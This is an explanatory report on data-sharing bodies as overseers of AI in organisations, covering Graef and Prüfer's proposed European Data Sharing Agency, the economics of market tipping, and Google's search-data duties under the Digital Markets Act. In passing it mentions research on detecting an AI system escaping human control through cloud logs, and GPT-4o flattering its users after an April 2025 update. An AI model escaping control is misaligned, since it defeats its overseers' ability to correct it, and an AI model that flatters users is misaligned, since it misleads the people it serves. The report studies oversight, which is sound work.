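# Data-sharing bodies as overseers of AI in organisations: designs, evidence and how to test them

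## What a data-sharing body is and what it could reveal about AI

A data-sharing body is an institution that collects data from several organisations, controls who may use it and checks that suppliers and users follow the rules. Finland has run one for health and social records since 2020. Scholars have proposed others for digital markets, where a few companies hold far more data about users than their competitors do.

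A data-sharing body matters for artificial intelligence because the people who need to judge an AI system rarely have the records they need. "AI in organisations" means the AI systems that make, shape or carry out an organisation's decisions, together with the people and procedures around them. For example, it includes both the program that sorts insurance claims and the clerk who accepts or overrides its decisions. Oversight is the ability of someone other than the operator to see what a system does, judge it and have it corrected. A data-sharing body would mainly help overseers see what a system does. Whether it could also help them judge or correct the system depends on its legal powers and the authorities it works with.

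Graef and Prüfer (2021), in *Governance of data sharing*, proposed the best-known European design, a European Data Sharing Agency that would make dominant firms share user information with rivals. User information is raw data about users' choices and characteristics, which a service logs automatically while people use it. The proposal was meant as competition policy, so anyone who wants to use the design to oversee AI has to argue that it also suits that purpose.

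Nobody appears to have published a detailed design for a data-sharing agency whose main task is AI oversight. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, recommending that Ireland consider "altruistic data sharing bodies". Authorities, public services, their suppliers and affected groups such as patients and employees would use them to exchange measurement methods and benchmark data. The one-paragraph recommendation does not specify who, if anyone, would have to supply data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust that would hold training data and verify that developers use nothing else, but outsiders would learn little from this about how a bank or ministry later uses the finished model.

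### What operators know and outsiders do not

UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, used a model named nH Predict in deciding whether patients should receive post-acute care, the treatment that follows a hospital stay. Plaintiffs in a current lawsuit say that the model overruled physicians, while the company says that it served only as a guide. Routine records would do much to settle the dispute by showing what the model recommended in each case, what the physician then decided, and how often appeals reversed the decision. If these records exist, the insurer is the most likely to have them.

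Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, found the same difficulty in a range of cases. State Farm, a home insurer, is accused in a lawsuit of giving Black policyholders' claims extra scrutiny. It admitted to using almost two dozen automated or rules-based tools but argued that employees handled each claim at their own discretion. If the court agrees, the policyholders will not be able to sue as a group. In Canada, a visa applicant challenged a refusal that involved Chinook, a program that lays out applicants' details for immigration officers. The Chinook spreadsheets had been deleted, as they routinely were every day, and the court found the officers' working notes irrelevant. Cen and colleagues call this pattern a Catch-22, because a claimant has to justify a request for access to evidence but usually needs that access to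 do so.

They also counted 24 American proceedings in which a party sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program for interpreting DNA evidence. The courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In one of the exceptions, a New Jersey case, the defence won access partly by pointing to a different DNA program, FST, whose code another court had already ordered to be made public. An audit of FST's code had found a design choice, not apparent from the documentation, that overestimated the likelihood of guilt. Evidence about one system thus helped the defence gain access to another, but only because one lawsuit happened to come before the other. An institution that regularly received records from several operators could make such comparisons without depending on lawsuits.

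Supervisors start from a better position than litigants because the law can let them demand documents, but they still have to know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, looked at AI that developers run only inside their own companies. This in-house use leaves none of the user reports, press coverage or researchers' tests that a product on the market generates. Regulators cannot reliably establish which internal systems exist or what they do, and so "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". The argument is about the most advanced AI developers. It is somewhat weaker for a bank or a welfare office, where rejected applicants at least know they were rejected, though they may not know whether software was involved. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) examines how far public sources can reveal an AI system escaping human control,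 and it finds a similar limit. The most consequential traces probably lie in cloud providers' logs, billing records and internal network data, which are out of reach unless rules compel disclosure.

An inspector with the right to enter one company at a time could deal with much of this. The case for collecting data from several organisations is that the operator does not have the whole record either. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sorted the information by who holds it. The company that hosts a model can tell how much each sector uses it. The firm that builds an application on the model knows what people use the application for. Effects on society show up in surveys or employment figures. Hiring is one of their examples. If many employers screen CVs with the same few systems, any discrimination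 in those systems recurs across employers. Each employer sees only its own rejections, so it would take pooled records to show that the same kinds of applicant are being rejected everywhere. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, make a similar point about harmful events, whose warning signs are scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and downstream developers.

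Public databases of AI incidents already try to assemble this picture from press reports and voluntary submissions, but they miss a good deal. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that to explain why an agent failed, an investigator needs logs of its activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. Voluntary databases usually lack sensitive material such as the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. A data-sharing body with legal powers might obtain this material and keep it confidential.

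A data-sharing body would not need access to everything an operator has. Cen and colleagues list seven things that operators have and challengers lack: the model, the data, the documentation, the logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. They argue that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, a challenger may be able to answer a question with supervised tests and good logs instead of the source code. If so, a data-sharing body could ask for the least sensitive records that would answer its question. It could also supply expertise, computing power and infrastructure itself, which few individual claimants could afford.

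A data-sharing body cannot collect records that nobody kept. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed officials at six German agencies and found that few had logging requirements specific to AI. Compliance units stepped in when a project started or changed, but rarely monitored it after approval. This is weak evidence, since it rests on six interviews in one country with people recruited through a course on AI. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) describes a similar problem in critical infrastructure, where staff put approved systems to unapproved uses that may leave nothing unusual in the logs. Even with good records, the cause of a failure may remain uncertain. Ezell and colleagues recount that when an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users, the company could only hypothesise that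 several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had combined badly.

The EU's AI Act will slowly improve the supply of records. It requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, as the European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organisations that use such systems, must keep the logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. A serious incident is a malfunction or other event that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duty to keep logs covers only those under the deployer's control, which may leave out a system that a supplier runs remotely. The duty is also not yet in force, because legislators postponed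 the high-risk rules this year. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and access to public benefits. Until then, a data-sharing body could find that many organisations have no duty under the Act to keep any records.

### Three purposes of sharing

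People who talk about data sharing often have quite different purposes in mind.

- Competition: a dominant search engine gives its logs of queries and clicks to smaller rivals so that they can improve their own results.
- Oversight: an insurer gives a supervisor the list of claims that its software marked as suspicious, so that the supervisor can check whether some groups come under suspicion more than others.
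- Learning: an airline reports a near miss, with the names removed, so that other airlines can avoid the same mistake.

A body built for one of these purposes may not suit another. For competition, Graef and Prüfer limit the duty to raw user information and exclude processed data and algorithms, arguing that a firm forced to give away its analysis would have less reason to invest in it. A supervisor needs almost the opposite, which is information about what the system produced from the data and what the organisation did next. Graef and Prüfer distinguish their scheme from the EU's Digital Services Act, under which online platforms give data to regulators checking compliance and to approved researchers studying risks to society.

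The threat of punishment makes it hard to combine oversight with learning. Stein and colleagues advise giving incident reporting a clear goal, typically either learning or accountability. People report their own mistakes more readily when they need not fear the consequences, so American aviation reporting includes limited immunity from enforcement, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes. But a supervisor that could never act on what it read would be weak. The two goals can be compatible. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites EU aviation law, which combines compulsory reports with non-punitive treatment of the people who make them, and suggests something similar for the AI Act. The same paper warns that organisations under-report when they fear exposing intellectual property, and protecting individual employees does not remove that fear.

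### Investigation, decision making and enforcement

Graef and Prüfer divide the work of a data-sharing scheme into three tasks, and this division also fits other schemes. Investigation means gathering and analysing information to establish whether there is a case for sharing. Decision making means settling who must share which data and who may use it. Enforcement means ensuring that data is shared as ordered. It includes building and running the technical system, because whoever runs that system can monitor compliance. The system may hold a data pool, which is one merged dataset that replaces many copies passed between firms. It may also be a secure processing environment, a closed computing system in which approved users can analyse data but cannot take the raw data out.

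Suppose a government set up such a body for CV-screening software. Its investigators would find out which employers use which products and what records the products generate. Its decision makers might then order large employers to submit scores and hiring outcomes, and might give labour inspectors and some researchers access to the data. Its technical staff would run the system, chase missing data and block any use that was not permitted.

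A data-sharing body could perform all three tasks perfectly and a biased product could still stay on the market, because none of the tasks includes ordering a change to the AI system. Graef and Prüfer's scheme does not need this power, because rivals who receive the data use it in their own services. Overseeing AI requires an authority that can order corrections and a reliable way to send it the findings.

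### Two kinds of cooperation, and the European model

The word "cooperative" has two senses here. In Graef and Prüfer's economic terms, a firm cooperates when it complies with its duty to share data and defects when it does not, so cooperation can be entirely compulsory. The AI Act uses the word similarly when it requires deployers to cooperate with the authorities. But authorities also cooperate with each other, for example when national regulators choose one regulator to lead a case for all of them. Oversight is cooperative in one of these senses when it depends on organisations supplying data, or on several authorities acting together, rather than on one inspector alone.

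Organisations can supply data voluntarily, which Stein and colleagues consider lighter and more flexible than compulsion. But voluntary data may over-represent the companies most willing to share it. Mandatory reporting reaches more companies, provided the authority knows enough to ask for the right information. Kwon and Casper doubt that it does for internal systems.

A European-style body combines an EU institution with national authorities. One model for Graef and Prüfer was the European Securities and Markets Authority, which supervises credit rating agencies. It has its own powers to investigate and enforce, but the heads of the national financial supervisors vote on its decisions. Supervision under the AI Act also has both levels, but the arrangement is less tidy. In a speech in March, the European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2026), observed that member states had made different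 choices about which national authorities to put in charge. Product safety divides the work further. For Ireland, Lewis and colleagues list the Health and Safety Authority for lifts, the communications regulator ComReg for radio equipment and the Health Products Regulatory Authority for medical devices. The same AI component could be used in products overseen by all three.

No institution seems to do all of this for AI, but six existing arrangements do parts of it. Two concern Google's search data, one under the EU's Digital Markets Act and the other under an American court ruling that relies on a Technical Committee. Two more come from outside digital markets: health data permit authorities in Finland and the EU, and aviation's shared safety data. The last two deal with algorithms directly. In one, workers and researchers examine a company's systems from outside, and in the other, organisations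 have begun to share incident reports and monitoring data about AI.

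## The European Data Sharing Agency proposed in 2021

Graef and Prüfer, a lawyer and an economist at Tilburg University, designed their agency to stop any one firm from taking over a certain kind of digital market. Their paper covers the economic problem, the legal duty, the choice of institution and the technical system.

### Why data-driven markets tip

The economic argument comes from *Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021), which calls a market data-driven if a firm can improve its product more cheaply the more user information it has. Search engines are the paper's main example. Every query and click gives the engine information about what people want at no extra cost, so the engine with the most users can then improve most cheaply.

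Suppose a small search engine spends heavily on developing a better idea than the market leader's and wins some users. The leader has far more queries and clicks to learn from, so it copies the improvement for less money and regains its lead, while the small firm still has to pay for the development. Investors expect this and do not fund the attempt. The leader knows nobody will challenge it, so it has little reason to improve either. Economists call the slide towards one dominant firm market tipping, and Graef and Prüfer are concerned about the low level of innovation afterwards.

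Prüfer and Schottmüller modelled two firms that take turns deciding how much to invest in quality. Almost any initial difference in quality tips the market towards one firm, and the other never regains more than a negligible share. Ordinary learning from experience is less dangerous to competition. An aircraft maker's costs fall with experience only down to some minimum, so a smaller rival that keeps selling can eventually catch up. It can also hire the leader's engineers, whereas hiring Google's engineers would not give a rival Google's logs. However, the model assumes that quality can rise without limit. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that if quality had a limit, a smaller firm could catch up as the leader approached that limit.

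Tipping can also spread from one market to another. Some search queries are about places, so a firm that dominates search can use its search logs to improve a map service. This gives it an advantage when it enters the map market, and the data it collects there may help it enter a third market.

If the leader has to share its user information, both firms face the same cost of improving quality, which removes the cause of tipping. In the model, the leader does not innovate less as a result. The net effect on welfare is ambiguous but likely to be positive where data makes a large enough difference to the cost of innovation. Graef and Prüfer would therefore have investigators test statistically whether a market is data-driven before imposing any duty to share.

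Two recent studies of web search give different impressions of how much the data matters. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), including Prüfer, kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied only the amount of data it used. More data about rare queries improved its results. These queries made up 74% of the traffic in their data and explained the overall quality gap between search engines. For some other types of query, they found that the small engine could already produce results about as good as Google's, personalisation aside.

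*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) examines Microsoft's Bing, Google's main rival on American desktop computers. Using Bing's logs, the researchers estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate, a common measure of how relevant results are, only from 23.5% to 24.8%. Their experiment with 2,354 internet users suggested that better results would not attract many people anyway. When they reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, its market share fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, too small a change to rule out chance. Experience of Bing mattered more, as a third of the Google users who accepted $10 to use it for two weeks chose to keep it afterwards. The researchers conclude that compulsory data sharing would have little effect on market shares, though they describe this part of their analysis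 as more speculative than the rest.

Both studies may be right. Allcott and colleagues find that each additional query improves a search engine less than the one before, and Bing already has very many. A small engine could gain much more from the same data. But it would still have to persuade people to try it, and Klein and colleagues themselves say that sharing is probably not enough to increase competition. So the evidence supports sharing as a way to help small firms build good products, but gives much less reason to think that sharing alone would end Google's dominance.

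### Who would share what, and with whom

Because the duty covers only raw user information, Google would hand over its logs of queries and clicks but keep the ranking system it has built with them. Rivals would have to develop their own ways of analysing the logs, and Graef and Prüfer expect this to give users a wider choice of products.

A firm would have to share data if it had at least 30% of the market, ideally measured by its share of users. At most three firms can reach that threshold in any one market. The threshold is lower than the 50% at which EU competition law presumes dominance because Graef and Prüfer also want to cover markets where a few firms are still competing for the lead. Imposing the duty on only one of them would distort that competition. Online travel agencies may be such a market. In the paper's figures, Booking had 41% of the industry's global revenue and Expedia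 had 32%, so both would probably have to share data, while Tripadvisor, with 4.6%, would not.

Prüfer and Schottmüller had suggested that every firm in a data-driven market could share its data, which would make the most data available. Graef and Prüfer rejected this because sharing is a burden for small firms, and because large firms would gain more by combining the data they receive with data from their other services.

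Any organisation active in the industry could receive the data, as could any other public or private organisation that could explain how it would use the data to serve users. The price would equal the supplier's cost of collecting the data, which is close to zero. Gatekeepers, the very large platform companies with special duties under the EU's Digital Markets Act, would be excluded because they could otherwise use the scheme to gather data from markets they had not yet entered. The Digital Markets Act already obliges Google to share search data, on terms that the Commission settled in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page. Graef and Prüfer's duty would extend to other data-driven markets and to firms that are not gatekeepers.

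Graef and Prüfer considered whether existing law could get enough data shared. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, users can take their personal data from one service to another. Too few are likely to do so, because much of the benefit goes to the new service's other users. Competition law can force a dominant firm to share data, but only in exceptional circumstances, such as when rivals cannot do without the data. Voluntary sharing does not look promising either. Von Grafenstein (2026), in *Resolving the value-for-risk dilemma by data (Governance) laws and other mechanisms*, observes that willingness to share data remains low despite the EU's many measures to encourage it.

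### Why the duty needs a regulator

Someone has to make sure that the large firms hand over all the data they owe, and that the receivers use it to improve their services and respect users' privacy. Graef and Prüfer considered eight kinds of institution for this work: personal ethics, dealings between two parties, social networks, associations, arbitrators, criminal organisations, courts and regulators. They started with the cheapest and moved to a more expensive one only when the cheaper ones would fail.

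Social networks, associations and arbitrators rely on ostracism, the threat to stop dealing with anyone who breaks the rules. Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, worked out when such threats succeed, with medieval merchants as their main case. In simplified form, a party complies voluntarily only if

L ≥ G

where G is what the party gains by breaking the rules now, and L is what it expects to lose later as a result, discounted to its present value. Suppose that breaking the rules ends the relationship for good. If the relationship is worth r a year, and the party values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, then L = δr / (1 − δ).

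For a merchant, r is positive, because expulsion from the community means losing profitable trade. For a dominant firm that has to share data, r is negative, because every year of sharing strengthens its competitors. Graef and Prüfer make this point in words, and an invented example shows how far the condition for voluntary compliance is from holding. Suppose sharing costs the firm €5 million a year and δ is 0.9. Withholding the data saves the firm €5 million this year, so G = 5. Its future "loss" is L = 0.9 × (−5) / 0.1 = −45, a further saving of €45 million. The firm would comply voluntarily only if −45 were at least 5. A more patient firm has even less reason to comply, because it cares more about the future years of sharing it could avoid, whereas patience normally helps cooperation by giving future losses more weight.

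The remaining institutions use coercion, which can impose penalties greater than the value of the relationship to the offender. Criminal organisations are unsuitable because they pursue their own profit or power, so that leaves courts and regulators. In the example, the firm would gain €50 million in total by withholding the data. If it thinks it has an even chance of being caught, only a fine of at least €100 million will deter it. If the chance is one in five, the fine has to be at least €250 million. Masten and Prüfer's condition for courts has the same form but also includes the cost of litigation. The law may not allow a fine large enough to make up for poor detection. Fines under EU competition law, for instance, cannot exceed 10% of a firm's turnover.

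The need for detection is a good reason to prefer regulators to courts. Judges are more impartial, but they know little about data-driven markets, and litigation is very expensive. A regulator can employ economists and data scientists, and it also learns about the industry informally. Graef and Prüfer conclude that a regulator would make fewer mistakes in cases that need expert knowledge. They do not say how large the fines should be or who would impose them, a notable gap because their argument depends on coercion.

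The receivers, by contrast, want the data to keep coming, so r is positive for them and the threat of losing access could work. The dominant firm is the wrong party to make that threat, because it has little reason to pay for checks on how its rivals protect privacy, and such monitoring might break competition law. An agency that controlled access could do the checks and exclude offenders.

### Three ways to divide the work

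Graef and Prüfer think a new, independent EU body with all the powers of investigation and enforcement would be the most efficient choice, other things being equal. But in the Meroni cases of 1958, the Court of Justice ruled against giving discretionary powers to bodies that the EU Treaties had not established, unless the law defines those powers precisely and limits the discretion. When the United Kingdom challenged the European Securities and Markets Authority's powers over short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall, the Court upheld them because they were precise enough. The law setting up a data-sharing agency would likewise have to specify the conditions for intervention. The European Commission's competition department could not simply take on the work, because it can enforce only the existing competition rules.

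Such a law would also need a basis in the Treaties. Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU create powers it lacks, but every member state must agree and the European Parliament does not act as co-legislator. Graef and Prüfer prefer Article 114, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the internal market. It requires only a qualified majority of member states and makes Parliament a co-legislator. The Commission chose the same basis for its proposed Digital Markets Act.

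Within these limits, Graef and Prüfer offer three ways to allocate investigation, decision making and enforcement.

| | Agency | Network | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | EU agency | Lead national authority | Lead national authority |
| Decision making | National authorities, voting on the agency's board | National authorities, acting through the network | National authorities, acting through the network |
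| Enforcement, including the technical system | EU agency | Lead national authority | EU agency |
| Existing model | ESMA | EU consumer and data protection law | Parts of both |

In the first option, the European Data Sharing Agency investigates a market and prepares a decision. The national competition authorities then vote on it as members of the agency's Board of Supervisors, where the Commission has a seat but no vote. If they approve it, the agency carries out the decision and runs the technical system for the whole EU.

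The second option has no central agency. The Commission's competition department alerts a Data Sharing Cooperation Network to a market that may be data-driven, and the national authorities choose one among them to lead the case. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, and the others can comment on it. If the lead authority rejects their objections, a European Data Sharing Board takes the final decision. The Board consists of the heads of all the national competition authorities and a non-voting representative of the Commission. The decision applies throughout the EU.

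Graef and Prüfer took the procedure for settling objections from the GDPR and the method of choosing a lead authority from consumer law. Under the GDPR, the lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its main establishment, which can leave a case with an authority too weak or underfunded to handle it. In the consumer protection network, the authorities involved choose whichever of them is best placed to lead. The main weakness of the proposed data-sharing network is duplication, because each of the 27 national authorities would need to be able to run a data pool.

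Graef and Prüfer favour the third, mixed option, in which the network investigates and decides while an EU agency runs the technical system. National authorities already know how to analyse markets and can share the work, and the EU needs to build the technical system only once. Graef and Prüfer write that this option requires no new powers of investigation or enforcement at EU level. That somewhat overstates its advantage, because it gives enforcement to a new EU agency. If enforcement includes imposing penalties as well as running the technical system, the law would have to create the power to impose them.

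A regulator close enough to an industry to understand it may end up serving that industry. Graef and Prüfer offer three safeguards against this kind of capture:

- Separate units handle investigation and technology. In the mixed option they belong to different organisations, so a firm would have to influence both.
- Independent experts run the technological unit, much as at the European Central Bank. They have fixed terms and must wait before taking a job in the regulated industry.
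- National authorities can object to a decision if the lead authority or the agency seems to have been captured.

The third safeguard works only if the other authorities know enough to object. They would rely heavily on an investigation they had not carried out, and a captured investigator could leave out awkward evidence. They would also notice a bad decision more easily than a failure to open a case. Graef and Prüfer support the safeguards with reasoning and analogies to existing institutions, so how well the safeguards would work together in a data-sharing agency remains an open question.

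### One pool instead of many copies

The technical system has to protect privacy without making the data useless. If a firm removes only names and other obvious identifiers, a receiver with other data may still be able to identify the users. If the firm shares only totals and averages, receivers cannot learn much. Synthetic data, an artificial dataset with the same overall patterns as the original, may partly avoid both problems, but it loses the link between what a person liked last month and what they want today.

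Graef and Prüfer propose that the large firms send their user information to a single pool. Competitors submit machine-learning algorithms, which train on the merged data inside the pool. A competitor can take away what its algorithm has learned but not the raw data. It could also leave the trained algorithm in the pool and run part of its service from there. A senior computer scientist at a search engine company told them that this would be technically possible in that industry. Findata, the Finnish health data authority, had a related system at the time, but its staff analysed the data for applicants, which Graef and Prüfer thought impractical for datasets as large as search logs.

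The pool also reduces the number of times raw data has to be transferred, for example when 3 firms have to share their data and 100 may receive it.

- If every supplier sends its data directly to every receiver, there are 3 × 100 = 300 links.
- If an intermediary collects the data and sends a merged copy to each receiver, there are 3 + 100 = 103.
- If the data stays in the pool, only the 3 links from the suppliers remain.

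These figures count only transfers of raw data. The 100 receivers still need connections to submit algorithms and collect results, and the agency must monitor them all. But this is much easier than tracking 100 copies of a dataset on other companies' computers. The agency can also see directly whether each supplier is delivering, which makes it more likely to detect a firm that withholds data.

### Free-riding, security and leakage

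A data-sharing policy could weaken competition before any data is shared. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, modelled an established firm and a new entrant that compete on price while learning from their customers. Without a sharing policy, the entrant may sell at a loss to attract customers and their data, which forces the established firm to keep its own price low. An entrant that expects to receive the data anyway has less reason to sell at a loss, which Hagiu and Wright call a form of free-riding. Consumers can then pay more until the data is shared.

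A simple case of the model illustrates the rough size of the effect. Suppose that one period of serving customers teaches a firm everything it can learn, and that this knowledge makes its product worth 10 more to consumers in every later period. Benefits to consumers in each period count for nine-tenths as much as those in the period before. The established firm already has the knowledge, and the law gives its data to the entrant after one period. If the two products are otherwise equally good, sharing raises the total value to consumers by 90. If the entrant's basic product is better by 1, sharing lowers that total by 9, because the entrant would otherwise have cut its price and won the customers at once. In this example, sharing hurts consumers whenever the entrant's advantage is between about 0.9 and 10, which is a wide range, but the possible harm is much smaller than the possible gain.

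Graef and Prüfer have three replies. The first is that, in Hagiu and Wright's own analysis, total welfare rises whenever sharing gives the entrant some chance of winning, even if consumers lose. This is correct, but it is an awkward defence of a proposal whose stated aim is consumer welfare.

Their second reply is stronger. Search engines and many similar services are free, so an entrant has no price cut to withdraw. Hagiu and Wright's model also gives another reason to intervene in such markets. If prices are fixed at zero, consumers choose whichever product is better today and ignore how good each could become, so the market may settle on the wrong firm. Still, a small search engine that expected to get Google's data next year might save money in other ways, such as by delaying its own development work.

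The last reply concerns the 30% threshold, which Graef and Prüfer think reflects Hagiu and Wright's finding that sharing is good for consumers when the firm receiving the data is far enough behind the leader. But the threshold determines only who has to give data, so a firm with 29% of the market could receive data from a rival with 31%, even though it is not far behind.

A pool containing the records of up to three large firms would attract hackers. Graef and Prüfer argue that it is still safer than making many copies. If 100 receivers each held a copy with an independent 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 63%. A single pool would be equally risky only if it were about 63 times as likely to be breached as any one copy. Compared with no sharing at all, however, the pool adds a new target and brings together information about people that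 separate companies used to hold. Graef and Prüfer accept that the security of the authority's system needs close attention, but they leave the technical details to computer scientists.

The proposal is weakest on leakage through trained models. Graef and Prüfer say that the pool reduces the need to anonymise data because no person at a receiving firm sees it, but they acknowledge in a footnote that a trained model can reveal characteristics of its training data and may count as personal data. A dishonest receiver could also design a model to memorise as many records as possible. The agency would therefore have to examine every model before it left the pool, a task that Graef and Prüfer do not describe. They suggest that some services could run from inside the pool. This would help because those models would never leave, but outsiders might still extract information from them with carefully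 chosen queries.

The GDPR would apply throughout. Graef and Prüfer argue that a law requiring firms to share personal data would itself provide the legal ground for sharing it, so users would not have to consent. They admit that this would be controversial. The law would have to limit the data to the minimum needed and state what recipients could do with it. For example, a company that received data to improve its search results could not use it for direct marketing without a separate legal ground.

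### What the agency could see of AI

The agency's value for AI oversight is an inference. It would be best able to examine the algorithms that competitors trained in the pool. It could record which company trained which model, when, and on what data, and it could run the same tests on every model. If 20 travel websites trained their ranking systems in the pool, the agency could test whether several of them steered people from poorer areas towards worse offers.

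The agency would need additional powers to supervise AI. In the proposal, its technological unit has a purely technical task. Companies would probably object that their algorithms are trade secrets. The GDPR's limits on reusing personal data would also apply to the agency. If the law allowed it to hold personal data only to promote competition, it could not assume that it could also use the data to supervise AI.

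The agency would not see some of the most important systems. Since a dominant firm keeps its algorithms, the agency might know a good deal about the models of 20 small search engines and almost nothing about Google's. It would also lose track of a model that left the pool. The company could train it further, combine it with other software or change how much weight employees gave to its recommendations, and the pool would contain no record of the decisions that followed. Hospitals, welfare offices and most employers would have no contact with the agency, because they neither compete in data-driven markets nor train their systems in its pool.

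An agency for AI oversight would therefore need organisations to have a duty to supply records of decisions instead, and the argument for compulsion would probably still apply. An insurer that hands over evidence of its own mistakes gains little from the relationship and may face penalties, so r is likely to be negative for it too. But r could be positive where organisations learn enough from each other's records to outweigh the risk of exposing their own.

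The Meroni limit could cause more trouble for an agency overseeing AI than for the one originally proposed. A law can define a 30% market share fairly precisely, but it is much harder to define in advance when an AI system treats people unfairly. An EU agency might be able to collect and compare the records while national authorities or the Commission decided whether the treatment was unfair.

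## Google's search data under the EU's Digital Markets Act

Google already has a duty much like the one Graef and Prüfer proposed, but no data-sharing agency oversees it. Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to give rival search engines access to its data on queries, rankings, clicks and views. The terms must be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory, and the gatekeeper must anonymise personal data first. The duty has applied to Google, so far the only such gatekeeper, since 7 March 2024.

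Google prepares and delivers the data itself, while the European Commission enforces the Act. Google's first dataset attracted almost no interest. On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted a binding decision, C(2026) 5091, that specifies what Google must share and how. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that this type of decision does not determine whether Google broke the law and cannot impose a fine. Sharing under the new rules must start in January 2027, almost three years after the duty to share data took effect.

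### The first dataset

PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries* reports that Google's 2024 offer let rivals see, for each query, how often a result appeared, its average position and how many people clicked on it. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. This rule and a smaller threshold for individual results together removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries.

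The loss was only 30% to 40% when measured by the number of searches, because popular queries passed the test. But the data lost included most of the data about rare queries, which Klein and colleagues found most useful to a small search engine.

The dataset was also on average four and a half months old when a customer received it, and it gave no location more precise than a country. A company with between €50 million and €500 million in European search revenue would have paid about €3.3 million for one full quarter. Google refused to supply AI chatbots that search the web. By the time of the decision, it had one licensee, which had bought only a small sample.

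In *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, Desfontaines (2026) blames Google's incentives and thinks a company with its expertise could have done much better. He is a privacy engineer whom the Commission paid to help design the replacement. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) disputes that low uptake proves failure. It argues that the law entitles rivals to workable access, but that they may gain little from anonymised data however well Google prepares it.

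Another possible explanation is that Google discards so much data because it believes the law requires it to make identification practically impossible before the data leaves its computers. But privacy cannot explain the price, which Google based on what it thought the data was worth.

### Two years of talks

The Commission first told Google that its plan needed improvement in December 2023, before the duty took effect. It did not open formal proceedings until January 2026, and it spent part of the intervening time trying to get the evidence it needed to judge Google's method. According to PPC Land, it asked for one week of Irish search data in March 2025, gained access in July, found inconsistencies, and received a corrected dataset in September. In February 2026 its outside experts asked for more data, which they could not use until April. Google replied that it had never intended the system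 in question for privacy testing and that its own outside experts had used it without difficulty.

In May 2026, Google proposed replacing each rare query, instead of dropping it, with the most similar query that at least 30 people had typed. For example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow". The two are almost identical to a language model, but the second no longer shows that the person wanted a bus. The Commission calculated that fewer than 10% of unique queries would keep their original wording over 13 months. Google then asked for about 90 more days to develop and test a method, but the Commission refused because the Act gave it six months to finish the case.

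### How the new anonymisation works

The Commission's method tests the parts of a query separately, so a query can pass even if nobody has ever typed it before. Google has to apply the method every day. Desfontaines divides it into five steps:

1. Google removes account names, IP addresses, exact times and other details that could link one person's searches to each other. This leaves a large collection of separate queries.
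2. Software picks out full names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items, each of which counts as one "entity". Every other word counts separately. If any word or entity in the query is too rare, Google drops the whole query. To pass, it must have appeared in searches by more than 50 signed-in users in the European Economic Area within 13 months.
3. Google drops queries that are longer than 95% of unique queries in the same language, since these may contain text that someone pasted by accident. The limit for English is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters.
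4. Google replaces the user's location with a region of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 people. At least 1,000 signed-in users with the same region, language and type of device must have searched that day. If there are too few, Google gives only the country, and if there are still too few, it drops the query.
5. Google links up to three queries again if they are clearly versions of the same search.

Suppose a dozen people a year search for "wheelchair friendly picnic spots ghent". Under the old rule, Google would drop the query because fewer than 30 people had typed that exact text. Under the new rule, the query passes the second step because each of its five words is common, and the third because, at 38 characters, it is short enough. If only 700 signed-in users searched in English on phones in the Ghent region that day, but at least 1,000 did so across Belgium, Google would give the location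 as Belgium.

A rival would then learn which results Google showed for this query, in what order, which ones the user opened and roughly how long they stayed. If the user had first typed "picnic spots ghent", the rival could also see that the two searches belonged together. If the query had included a parcel tracking number, Google would have dropped it entirely.

The new test of words and entities removes between 10% and 20% of unique queries, according to PPC Land. The length limit removes some more. The European Commission says 95% of users are in groups of at least 29,000, far above the minimum of 1,000, while Desfontaines puts the figure at 25,000.

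### Who can use the data, and for what

A recipient must offer a search engine, which can be part of an AI chatbot, and have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if it is less than two years old, have raised more than €50 million. Google can reject companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a foreign state that poses a serious security risk. Graef and Prüfer would have let any organisation with a good plan apply, except gatekeepers. The Commission instead sets minimum requirements and lets very large companies take part, though they may have to pay more.

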